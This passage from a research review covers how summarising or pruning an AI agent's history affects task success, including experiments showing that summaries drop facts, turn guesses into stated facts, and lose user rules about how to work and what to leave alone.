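The coding results directly support the externalisation hypothesis. Three quarters of the way through a run, an agent with no memory of its work succeeded 71.9% of the time if it had the saved files, compared with 15.6% if it had to start over with the same number of actions. A search agent has no saved files, so everything it has learned is in its context. When that context was cleared at the same point in a run, the agent nearly always failed without a summary and failed about two times in three with one.

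An agent that has its saved files can still benefit from its history. When the agent was at least halfway through a task, adding a summary of that history raised coding success by another 14 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the summary supplies information missing from the files, such as earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and the next step. The summary made no clear difference a quarter of the way through, perhaps because the agent had decided little by then.

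With a summary, coding runs succeeded 86.9% of the time if the agent had edited a file before the interruption and 53.0% if it had not. Runs with an edit also did better at each of the three stages, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference. At the quarter mark, they succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for runs without an edit. But the researchers didn't control when agents made their first edit, and agents probably make one sooner on easy tasks. Whether the agent had also run tests made almost no difference.

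### What summaries leave out

A summary can do harm by omitting or changing information. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol compare the summaries with the original histories. Among failed runs, those whose summary had lost an important fact were 18 points more likely to repeat finished work. Other summaries presented a guess as fact, which was more common in runs that ended early with a wrong answer than in runs that used up their actions. For example, if the login agent writes in its trace that the server's clock may be drifting, and the summary shortens this to "cause: clock drift", the doubt is lost and the next agent may repair the wrong thing.

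Summaries also tend to drop rules about how to do the work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the instructions for summarising explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary built on the last, so a dropped rule rarely came back.

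The same thing happens to instructions from real users. In 44 coding sessions, compaction lost 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Agents can often recover a requirement from the half-finished program, but files rarely record what the user asked the agent not to touch.

Part of the remedy is to carry the original task over word for word, as Chen and colleagues always did, so that a summary cannot lose it. This protects the rules a user gives at the start, but not corrections made mid-session or constraints the agent discovers.

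Salle and colleagues also tested whether summaries depend on the agent's reasoning by removing it before the model wrote its summary. GPT-5.4's score at reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. Each condition had at most six runs, so the size of GPT-5.4's drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, the reasoning contained useful information that the summariser couldn't get from the tool calls and outputs, and a harness should summarise the reasoning before deleting it.

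Saving the full history to a file is another way to avoid losing information, but it didn't improve results for any of these models, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to 0.24. An archive helps only if the agent notices that something is missing and looks for it, and an agent whose summary has dropped a rule has no reason to search for that rule.

Deleting parts of an agent's history can shorten it without rewriting the rest. In Satish and colleagues' experiments with Qwen on software repairs, summaries lowered success by 11 points, while clearing old tool outputs mostly preserved it at about the same number of tokens. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that dropping the oldest turns was competitive with summaries as long as the cut was moderate. Its agents could look up lost facts again, so the paper attributes the harm from summaries partly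 to agents losing track of what they had finished, what remained and whether to stop. Keeping recent turns word for word would avoid some of this, which is consistent with the finding that an agent with only its latest reasoning did as well as one with all of it.

An agent can score higher with a well-chosen part of its history than with all of it. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that keeps the passages most relevant to the next request, without rewriting them. On the coding benchmark SWE-Together, the method used about half the history and scored higher than the full history did, by 4.1 points with one model and 0.8 with another. It gained much more, 19.8 and 41.2 points, on conversations like Laban and Hayashi's, where a user reveals the task piece by piece.

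For the login agent, a useful note might read: "Retry reuses expired credential, confirmed by test. Clock checked, fine. Longer lifetime rejected, only delays the failure." The note is about 20 words long and records two things that `auth.py` doesn't. Notes of similar length were enough to preserve a secret word in Hangman, but the model knew in advance what it had to remember. An agent 20 turns into a repair has to decide what to record before it knows which findings it will need.
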